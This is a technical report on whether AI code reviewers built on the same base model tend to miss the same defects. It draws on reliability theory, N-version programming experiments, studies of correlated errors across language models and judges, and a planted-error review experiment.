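# Do AI code reviewers that share a base model miss the same defects?

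## What it means for two reviewers to miss the same defect

An AI code reviewer is a language model, together with its prompt and tools, that reads code and reports defects. It usually reviews a proposed change before developers merge it into the shared code. Engineers have long done this job for one another. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) lists the purposes of code review as defect detection, knowledge transfer and shared code quality, and describes a second engineer who decides whether to ship a change as it is, edit it lightly or reject it. Workflows built from several language models now copy part of this arrangement by having one model draft the code and another inspect it. One motive is volume, since models now generate code faster than people can review it (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*).

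A single AI reviewer misses defects, so teams add a second or a third in the hope that one will catch what another overlooks. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the everyday example of asking a colleague to check one's arithmetic. This is more reassuring than repeating the sum oneself, because the colleague will probably make different mistakes.

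Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of the defects in a program. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the defects get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, 20% still get past, and the second reviewer costs money but catches nothing new. The value of a merge gate, a rule that decides from the reviewers' reports whether a change may go in, depends on where real reviewers fall between these two figures. Products with different names may share a base model, the pretrained network from which vendors tune one or more products, which is a reason to suspect that they miss the same defects.

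In this report, a reading is one complete review of one piece of code in a fresh session. A miss is a real defect that a reading does not report. Recall is the share of known defects that a reading reports, and the miss rate is one minus recall. A false positive is a report of a defect in code that is correct by the study's standard.

### Four things that pass for "the same model"

In the narrowest sense, "the same model" means the same weights run in two separate sessions with the same prompt, tools and settings. Two such runs form a same-model pair. Their reports can still differ, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Settings matter because one model at two effort settings behaves like two reviewers of different ability. Effort controls how much work a model does before it answers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had three Claude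 5.5 models review patches to Django, a web framework, and the models accepted fewer plausible-but-wrong patches at high effort than at low.

People also say reviewers share a model when their prompts differ, for example when one prompt is about security and another about logic. The prompt can greatly change what a reviewer flags. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested reviewers on short Python functions that pass their visible tests but fail hidden ones. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling reviewers to look for what the visible tests do not cover, raised the number of defective functions flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct code also rose by 12.5 points, though the uncertainty range included no increase. If an experiment changes both the model and the prompt, people can therefore attribute to the model a difference that the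 prompt caused.

Then there are separate products that vendors have tuned from one base model. These are the pairs that the question is really about, and outsiders often cannot identify them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where both models of a pair were wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer in 97% of those cases, which fits with one of them being built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so in 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers know of no public statement that links the two. A common origin would explain the figure, but the figure cannot prove one. (Choosing the same wrong option is also a different event from overlooking the same defect.)

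In its loosest sense, "sharing a base model" means belonging to the same model family, which is one developer's line of models. Models of different sizes or generations from one developer may or may not share a base. Vendors often don't disclose this, so studies use the model name, family or vendor as a proxy for the base model.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) treat a coding agent as a model plus a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. They list overlapping model lineages among the confounders of their own experiment. Even a recorded model name can be weak evidence of which model ran. Song recorded the model each session requested, but without confirmation of the exact version the vendor served. A cross-model pair, two reviews by different models, will usually differ in several of these respects at once.

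### The joint miss rate and its reference

The joint miss rate of a group of reviewers is the share of defects that all of them miss. Union recall is the share that at least one reviewer reports, which equals one minus the joint miss rate.

A joint miss rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is the independence reference, which is the joint miss rate expected if the reviewers' misses were independent. It equals the product of their individual miss rates. If one reviewer misses 30% of defects and the other misses 40%, the reference is 12%. If both miss the same 25% of defects, their misses coincide about twice as often as expected under independence.

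Running the reviewers in separate sessions, with no access to each other's reports, is not enough to bring the joint miss rate down to the reference. The reason has been in the literature on reliable software since the 1980s.

### Why separate readings still miss together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied a different kind of redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. Engineers often estimated the reliability of such systems by multiplying the versions' failure rates, as they did for hardware. Eckhardt and Lee asked when this is valid.

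For each input, they defined θ as the proportion of all potential programmers whose version of the program would fail on it. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so θ varies. They showed that separately written versions fail independently only if θ is the same for all inputs, apart from inputs that never occur. In their illustration, two coins are tossed under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and 0.6 under the other, so each comes up tails half the time. Both come up tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give, solely because they are tossed under the same condition.

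Littlewood and colleagues applied the argument to the search for faults in a single program, as in code review. A defect replaces the input, and one application of a detection method replaces the program version. θ is then the per-defect miss probability, the chance that a reviewer misses a given defect in one reading. The average of θ over all defects, m, is the reviewer's miss rate.

1. Take one defect and two readings by the same model in fresh sessions. Nothing passes between the sessions, so the chance that both miss this defect is θ × θ, or θ².
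2. Average over all defects. The joint miss rate is the mean of θ².
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. So the mean of θ² equals m² plus the variance of θ.

joint miss rate of a same-model pair = m² + Var(θ)

The first term is the independence reference. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when all defects are equally hard for the reviewer. Littlewood and colleagues consider it certain that this never happens with a real method, so a same-model pair will always miss more than the reference. A defect that the first reading missed is probably one of the hard ones, so the second reading is more likely to miss it too. The chance of a second miss rises from m to m + Var(θ)/m.

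At the other extreme, a reviewer that gave the same report every time would have θ equal to 0 or 1 for each defect. The joint miss rate would equal m, and a second reading would add nothing. Re-reading is worthwhile only because language models' outputs vary randomly, and it helps only on defects with θ strictly between 0 and 1.

The same steps apply to two different models, with θA replacing one θ and θB the other. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the earlier theory in this way to programs that teams write using deliberately different methods, since inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

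joint miss rate of a cross-model pair = mA·mB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when the defects that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and zero when the two difficulties are unrelated. It is negative when the defects that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than the independence reference. The covariance cannot be negative for a same-model pair.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory for separately written programs and says that nobody at the time could justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. It also stresses that the formulas describe averages, so a particular system may do better or worse, and the dependence between its parts has to be measured. The 2000 paper gives more reason to expect negative covariance in fault detection, since different detection methods can target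 different faults.

A low miss rate doesn't prevent this excess either. The excess comes from the spread of θ, which is large relative to the average θ when a good reviewer's few misses all fall on the same few defects. The 2001 review gives a made-up example with five possible inputs, in which a random program fails 0.58% of the time and two such programs fail together 0.37% of the time. Multiplying the rates would have given about 0.003%, too low by a factor of about a hundred.

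### An example with two kinds of defect

Suppose half the defects in a program are easy for a certain reviewer, which misses each with probability θ = 0.1, and half are hard, with θ = 0.9. On average, one reading misses 50% of all defects. Two readings both miss an easy defect with probability 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.81, so both miss 41% of all defects on average. If their misses were independent across all defects, that figure would be 25%. The difference, 0.16, equals the variance of θ. When the first reading misses a defect, the second also misses it 82% of the time.

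More readings help slowly. Five readings leave about 29.5% of the defects unreported, compared with 3.1% if misses were independent. By then, practically all the easy defects have been found, and those left are in the hard half. Ten readings still leave about 17% unreported.

If a different model that also misses 50% of defects on its own does the second reading, the number of defects that both readings miss depends on which ones that model tends to miss.

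| Second reading by | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| the same model | 0.16 | 41% |
| another model with the same hard defects | 0.16 | 41% |
| another model with unrelated hard defects | 0 | 25% |
| another model with the opposite strengths | −0.16 | 9% |

The second row is the concern when two products share a base model. Their reports may read quite differently, yet together they catch no more defects than one product run twice. But the row could equally describe two products with different base models, if the hard defects are hard for every reviewer.

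Littlewood and colleagues had real data of this kind from an experiment in which students looked for faults in simulated railway signalling software. Some students checked the code by reading it, and others tested it by running it. Each of two programs contained eight faults inserted on purpose, so their locations were known. After exclusions, there were 27 checkers and 36 testers. Littlewood and colleagues estimated θ for each fault as the share of students who missed it. The groups differed sharply on some faults. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault in the second program.

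| Expected joint miss rate | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| one checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| independence reference for the mixed pair | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, the covariance was negative and the mixed pair beat the reference. In the first, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair was still the best of the three. So a mixed pair can be worth having even when its misses are positively correlated. The data cover only sixteen faults, and the pair figures were calculated from the formula because no actual pairs took part. The two people in each same-method pair also shared only a method and training. Reading code differs from running it more than two language models reading the same text differ from each other, so the negative covariance in the second program is no reason to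 expect one between such models.

The same data show that estimating joint misses from recall on each type of defect can give too low a figure. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the sixteen faults into two classes and used only the class averages, the expected joint miss rate of two checkers, over both programs, fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, because the averages hid differences in difficulty within each class. A study that multiplies miss rates within categories such as "logic" or "security" will likewise make reviewers look more independent than they are.

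### Shared findings and shared misses

Many comparisons of reviewers report the overlap of their findings, which is easier to obtain than the overlap of their misses. The common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of findings that two reviewers share divided by the number of different findings they made between them. If each finds 30 defects and 20 are common to both, they found 40 different defects and the overlap is 50%. There are two reasons why a low overlap doesn't show that the reviewers have different blind spots.

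Jaccard overlap changes with recall even when two reviewers miss defects independently. If both have a recall of 20%, their overlap is 11%. At 50% it is 33%, and at 90% it is 82%. Unequal recall also caps the overlap. If one reviewer finds 60% of the defects and the other finds 30%, their overlap cannot exceed 50%, even if the stronger reviewer finds everything the weaker one does. A cross-model pair can therefore show less overlap than a same-model pair merely because one reviewer finds fewer defects.

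The measure also leaves out defects that neither reviewer reported, which are the ones that matter here. Reviewers A and B each report the same findings in both rows below, and only the number of defects in the code differs.

| Defects in the code | Both catch | Only A | Only B | Both miss | Jaccard overlap | Both miss, if independent | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 8 | 0.17 |
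| 200 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 160 | 50% | 144.5 | 0.61 |

The last column holds the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no outcomes. Call the four counts a (both catch), b (only A catches), c (only B catches) and d (both miss). Then

phi = (a·d − b·c) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)]

Phi is zero when the number of joint misses matches the independence reference, positive when there are more and negative when there are fewer. In the example with easy and hard defects, it is 0.64 for the same-model pair and −0.64 for the pair with opposite strengths. Computing phi requires knowing d, which requires a full list of defects. Planted defects and hidden tests supply such a list, but for ordinary code one can only estimate what everybody missed.

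*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of phi for programs that language models write. If two programs fail Fi and Fj of T tests, independence predicts Fi·Fj/T shared failures, and the paper's Z score expresses how far the observed number departs from that. Z equals phi times the square root of T − 1, so a phi of 0.17 gives a Z of about 1.2 with 50 tests and about 12 with 5,000. The strength of the association is the same in both cases, but Z measures how sure one can be that some dependence exists. The researchers note that their baseline treats all tests as equally likely to fail, and they analyse ordinary and edge-case tests separately to reduce the problem. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, difficulty will still vary within each group, so one should expect a positive Z from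 any two programs, related or not.

Phi cannot reach 1 when two reviewers have different miss rates. If one misses 20% of defects and the other misses 50%, phi is at most 0.5, even if the second reviewer misses every defect the first one misses. It is safest to report phi with the joint miss rate and both individual miss rates.

### The comparison that answers the question

A joint miss rate above the independence reference does not show that a shared base model is the cause. Some defects are hard for every reviewer, perhaps because the evidence is in a file that none of them opened, and these raise the joint miss rate of all pairs alike. Others are hard only for a certain model. Both kinds raise the joint miss rate of a same-model pair, while mainly the first kind raises that of a cross-model pair. The difference between the two pairs' joint miss rates therefore isolates the effect of using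 one model twice.

The average joint miss rate of the two same-model pairs, A with A and B with B, exceeds the joint miss rate of A with B by half the mean squared difference between θA and θB, taken over the defects. Mixing two models therefore doesn't reduce the joint miss rate if they have the same miss probability on every defect, and it helps more the further apart their probabilities are. Littlewood and colleagues use this squared difference as their measure of diversity, and they prove that when the two same-method pairs do equally well, the mixed pair does better than either.

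The comparison requires reviewers with equal recall. Suppose reviewer A from the example, with θ of 0.1 and 0.9, is paired with B, a stronger model that halves both figures to 0.05 and 0.45. B finds the same defects hard as A does and has no special strengths. Two readings by A miss 41% of defects, one reading by each misses 20.5%, and two readings by B miss only about 10%. The mixed pair beats two readings by A only because B is the stronger model, and using B twice is better still. The averaging formula nevertheless credits the mixed pair with a gain of about 5 points, all of it due to unequal ability. Song concedes that replacing the reviewer model also changes its capability, so none of the comparisons in that experiment isolates the independence of the model.

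False positive rates must also be equal when comparing pairs of reviewers, because a pair can miss fewer defects just by flagging more code, which is not evidence about their blind spots. A reviewer that flags half of all code at random has a θ of 0.5 for every defect, so its misses are independent and two readings together miss only 25% of defects, but they also flag 75% of the correct code. Real reviewers show a milder form of this tradeoff. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, union recall rose from 10.7% after one reading to 30.0% after eight, by which point the readings had together flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

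The test needs each model to review the same known defects at least twice, in fresh sessions, with the same prompts, tools and effort settings. The models' recall and false positives also need to be matched. This would show whether using two models is better than using one model twice. To attribute the effect to the base model, an experiment would also need to compare two products tuned from one base with two equally capable products tuned from different bases. Few studies vary only the base model, since most change the model name, family or vendor, and the reviewer's ability usually changes too.

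## Do separately written programs and different language models fail together?

Long before language models reviewed code, engineers tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee modelled N-version programming, which takes a vote among separately written versions of a program. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, so the assumption mattered in practice.

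### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Nine were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and all were told not to discuss the work. The programs read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs. They counted a failure when a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

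Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's own test put the result about 100 standard deviations from the prediction for independent failures.

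All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared education does not explain why the programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they both failed on 325.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is not equivalent when the computer works to limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that compilers and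 tests may catch mostly individual slips and miss the common faults. If testing does work that way, code reviewers see a disproportionate share of common faults, because they usually see a change after it has passed its tests.

The experiment covered one problem, programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. It was also controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that proponents of N-version programming had misdescribed their work. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs were harder than others, that would be enough to refute the experiment's independence model, even if no two programmers shared a misconception.

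### The same specification in the hands of coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models running in five harnesses. Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

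Much of the overlap comes from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. Within each programming language, the programs had 419 coincident failures, most likely on the same inputs each time. Counting inputs doesn't measure how many programs share a mistake, because two programs that share it produce as many coincident failures as sixteen do.

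Pairwise figures are more informative. Among programs that failed at least once (phi is undefined for the others), 34 of 52 pairs from the same harness (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different harnesses (55%). The difference is modest. Each same-harness pair shared the product and usually the vendor, since Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models and Codex ran only OpenAI's. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of harness, model and language once, so they could not compare two programs that the same model wrote under identical conditions.

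They also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with agents is useful. But one program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 total failures, and any two sound programs outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, probably because of the circle mistake, since voting doesn't help when two of the three programs share a misconception.

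### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

Nogueira and colleagues used many more problems, and they did have each model write several programs under identical conditions. They asked twelve models to solve each of 224 programming-contest problems five times in each of five languages with each of three prompts. One prompt gave a plain instruction, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem.

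To measure how much dependence reduces the benefit of voting, they compare the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced. A program or voting group counts as reliable on a problem if it passes every test. The calculation for a group of three or five programs is as follows.

1. Average the reliability of the members.
2. Subtract this average from the reliability of the group's majority vote. The difference is the actual gain.
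3. From each member's share of failed tests, compute the chance that a majority would pass one test if failures were independent. Multiply this chance across all the tests to get the group's reliability under independence.
4. Subtract the members' average from that figure. The difference is the possible gain.
5. Add up the actual gains over all groups, add up the possible gains, and divide the first total by the second.

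Suppose three programs each fail one of 30 tests. None passes all 30, so their average success rate is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority would fail a given test with probability 0.0033, and the majority vote would pass all 30 with probability 0.91, which is the possible gain. The actual vote passes all 30 only if the three programs fail different tests. If this happens in 40% of such groups, the ratio of actual to possible gain is 0.40/0.91, or 0.44.

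Nogueira and colleagues found ratios of 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. By their counts, 68% of the retained programs pass every test, so the 0.88 presumably uses a different weighting or a subset of the tests. The ratio depends strongly on whether a group's members come from one model.

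| Feature | All three share it | At least two values among three | All five share it | At least two values among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In groups of three, each of the twelve models gained more from being combined with another model than with more copies of itself. The 0.44 may understate the benefit of mixing, since a group with two programs from one model and one from another counts as mixed. But no combination was more reliable than the best model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 when combined with GPT-4.1-mini.

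Models from different vendors could still fail together. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two of the weaker models, were one of the most strongly correlated pairs. The models also included a general Qwen 2.5 model and two specialised for code, which are closer to the case of several products built on one base model. The paper does not report results for them as a group.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary tests, with the average Z score rising from 2.04 to 3.39. Most of this increase occurs because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Measured by phi, the overlap rose only from about 0.68 to 0.77.

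The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Knight and Leveson saw something similar with the cosine mistake, which made four programs fail between 71 and 206 times each but caused coincident failures on only eight inputs. Counting failures can therefore miss a mistake that several programs share.

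### Picking the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues looked for errors that language models share. They used the stored answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and labelled 450 of those pairs by hand.

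For the leaderboards, they measured agreement when both err, which is how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would produce agreement 12.7% of the time, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

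These chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose 70% of wrong answers to a question with three wrong options fall on one of them, and the rest split evenly. Two unrelated models would then agree 54% of the time when both are wrong, not far below 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applied a related correction to GPT-4.1 and Claude on 46 science questions. In one comparison the two had only 12 wrong answers in common, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant.

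Differences between pairs of models are more useful here than the average, because all pairs answered the same questions. Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement when the other features are held constant. The last row below is the sum of their coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

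| Added to agreement when both err | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021, not significant |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

(For the résumés, the outcome is the correlation between the two models' deviations from the human ratings, and accuracy means correlation with those ratings.)

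Base architecture is the closest of these variables to a shared base model, since many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were tuned by users from a large developer's base. But two models with the same architecture can still have different weights, so the 7.6 points are not specific to models tuned from the same base. The standard errors are also probably too small, because the regression treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations when they come from only 349 models.

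On HELM, high accuracy in both models adds about six times as much agreement as a shared developer. Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve. They note that Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that also uses the probability a model gives to each option. But accurate models make errors on fewer and harder questions, which may have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how hard a question is or how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

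Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern for programs, with stronger models failing in more distinctive ways. This may be partly arithmetic, because a strong model fails far fewer tests than a weak one it is paired with, and unequal failure rates limit how high phi, and therefore Z, can go. The two results don't show whether better reviewers would miss more of the same defects.

### Newer and stronger models

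*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges that pick the better of two responses. With only two options, two judges that are both wrong must have made the same choice, so there is no need to measure separately whether they made the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. (Even if all their errors coincided, these error rates would limit the ratio to about 12 to 14.) With three Gemini models included, the correlation averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 within Gemini. Using a different provider therefore did not make errors more independent among these judges.

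Wrong labels could produce part of this result. If the test set labels the worse response as better, every competent judge is marked wrong on that pair, and such pairs make up a larger share of an accurate judge's recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this check for their main group of small open models, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs.

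One of their experiments resembles the case of two products built on one base model. They tuned two judges from the same Qwen model with the same reinforcement-learning method, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These judges certainly share a base model, but they also share a training method, and two companies tuning one base for their own products would introduce further differences.

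The prompt also mattered. In the main group, five small models each judged under two kinds of prompt. On RewardBench, the correlation between the same model's errors under the two prompts was 0.078 lower than the correlation between different models' errors. On another dataset, it was 0.19 higher.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author company preprint, compared 15 models from nine providers. On a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, the error correlation was 0.53 between models in the same provider's family and 0.46 between models in different families. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. As in Kim and colleagues' data, errors were more correlated within families, but most of the correlation remained across families.

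Chen also criticises the reliance on pairs, because groups of models can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations but differ in how often all members fail together. That rate limits how accurate any method of choosing among their answers can be. In a larger test, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. On programming problems graded by running the code, all the models tested failed together on 7.9%. A team with five AI reviewers that measures only pairs could likewise underestimate how many defects all five miss.

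*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### From wrong answers to missed defects

Kim and colleagues' measure has no direct counterpart for missed defects, because two reviewers that miss a defect have no wrong option to agree on. Agreement on wrong options is closer to two reviewers reporting the same false positive. The measure also covers only cases in which both models err, while a merge gate's effectiveness depends on how often those cases occur. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them failed together on only 1.6%.

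The correlations that Chen and Hossain and colleagues report are a better guide because they reflect how often both models are wrong. But their models had to answer every question. A code reviewer chooses which files to open and which possible defects to report, so it can miss a defect it would have recognised if asked about that line. Two reviewers on one base model could make these choices similarly, or differently because of their prompts and tools, and tests with fixed questions cannot show which.

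In the programming experiments, Nogueira and colleagues' ratio of 0.44 applies to majority votes, which fail when most members fail. A merge gate that acts on any single report misses a defect only when every reviewer misses it, so the ratio doesn't estimate how much a second reviewer adds. Their finding that a model repeats its own mistakes more than those of other models is more likely to apply to such a gate.

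How far these findings apply to code review depends on why a reviewer misses a defect. If a model has wrongly learned that the circle through three points is always the smallest one around them, it will write the faulty code and will probably approve the same fault in someone else's code. But a model may make a slip while writing code and easily catch the same slip when reading. Reviewers can also run the code or compare it with the specification.

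Reviewers built on different models still share the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that mixing models from different vendors can restore some independence for faults detectable from the specification, but not for faults in the specification itself. If the specification requires the wrong behavior, reviewers who check the code against it will all pass the same defect, whatever their base models.

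## An experiment with 150 planted errors: one model twice against two models

Song had language models search freely for planted errors, and compared two readings by one model with one reading by each of two models. This is close to the comparison needed to answer the question, except that the two models also differ in vendor and ability.

### Thirty texts and ten kinds of review

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each artifact: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in the intended environment, something a reader could misunderstand, and an important omission.

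*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives examples from the same set. A function for counting business days checks whether the weekday number is at least 6 instead of at least 5, so it counts Saturdays as working days. A tutorial on login tokens signs two kinds of token with the same key. A script credits OpenAI with the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created. Catching this last error takes general knowledge and no skill at reading code.

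The experiment ran each of ten review conditions three times on each of the 30 artifacts, for 900 sessions in total. The table gives each condition's average F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error.

| Reviewer | What it sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | the conversation that produced the artifact | 27.1% |
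| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | the conversation and its first review | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | the original request and the artifact | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | the artifact only | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | the request and the artifact | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | the artifact only | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the request and the artifact | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the artifact only | 29.0% |
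| a lighter Gemini model | the request and the artifact | 24.0% |
| a lighter Gemini model | the artifact only | 27.0% |

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from Opus in a fresh session. In the main comparison, both models saw only the artifact and had instructions to check the same five things. Opus ran through the agent tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and GPT-5.4 ran through OpenAI's API, so the base model, the vendor and the surrounding software all differed. Opus had also written the texts and errors it was reviewing.

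A program decided which findings matched which errors by awarding points:

- 3 points if the finding cites the same line as the planted error, or 1 point if it cites a line within five lines of it
- up to 4 points for the share of the error's keywords that appear in the finding's description
- 1 point if the finding gives the right type of error

A finding needs 2 points to count as a catch, so citing the right line is enough even if the finding describes a different problem. A correct description can fail if it uses different words. A finding about a real defect that nobody planted counts as a false positive. Song did not check the program's decisions by hand.

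### What each pair caught

In the first run, Opus caught 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. Together they caught 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Opus readings together caught 64, or 42.7%. The difference is 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 and a p-value of .006 after adjustment for three comparisons.

These are the counts for the cross-model pair:

| | GPT-5.4 catches | GPT-5.4 misses | Total |
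|---|---|---|---|
| Opus catches | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Opus misses | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the misses were independent, both reviewers would miss 94 × 86 / 150 errors, or about 54. They both missed 65. Phi, the correlation between their misses, works out at about 0.31. (Song reports the counts. The expected number and phi are arithmetic from them.)

A similar table for the two Opus readings requires knowing which runs were paired. The three runs caught 56, 37 and 29 errors, and pairs of runs caught between 45 and 64. Any pair that includes the first run catches at least 56, so the pair that caught 45 must be the second and third runs. The pair that caught 64 is therefore the first run and one of the other two. Whichever run that was, it added 8 errors to the first run's 56. The expected numbers and phi are again calculated from these counts.

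| | Opus and GPT-5.4 | Opus runs 1 and 2 | Opus runs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 35 | 29 | 21 |
| Only Opus run 1 catches | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Only the other reading catches | 29 | 8 | 8 |
| Both miss | 65 | 86 | 86 |
| Both miss, if independent | 54 | 71 | 76 |
| Phi | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The same-model pair missed far more errors, but its misses were not clearly more dependent. The cross-model pair had 11 more joint misses than expected if misses were independent, and the same-model pair had 15 or 10 more. If Song paired runs 1 and 3, phi is nearly equal for the two pairs.

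Jaccard overlap leads to a similar conclusion for these readings. The cross-model pair shared 35 of its 85 catches (41%), and the Opus pair shared 29 of 64 (45%) or 21 of 64 (33%).

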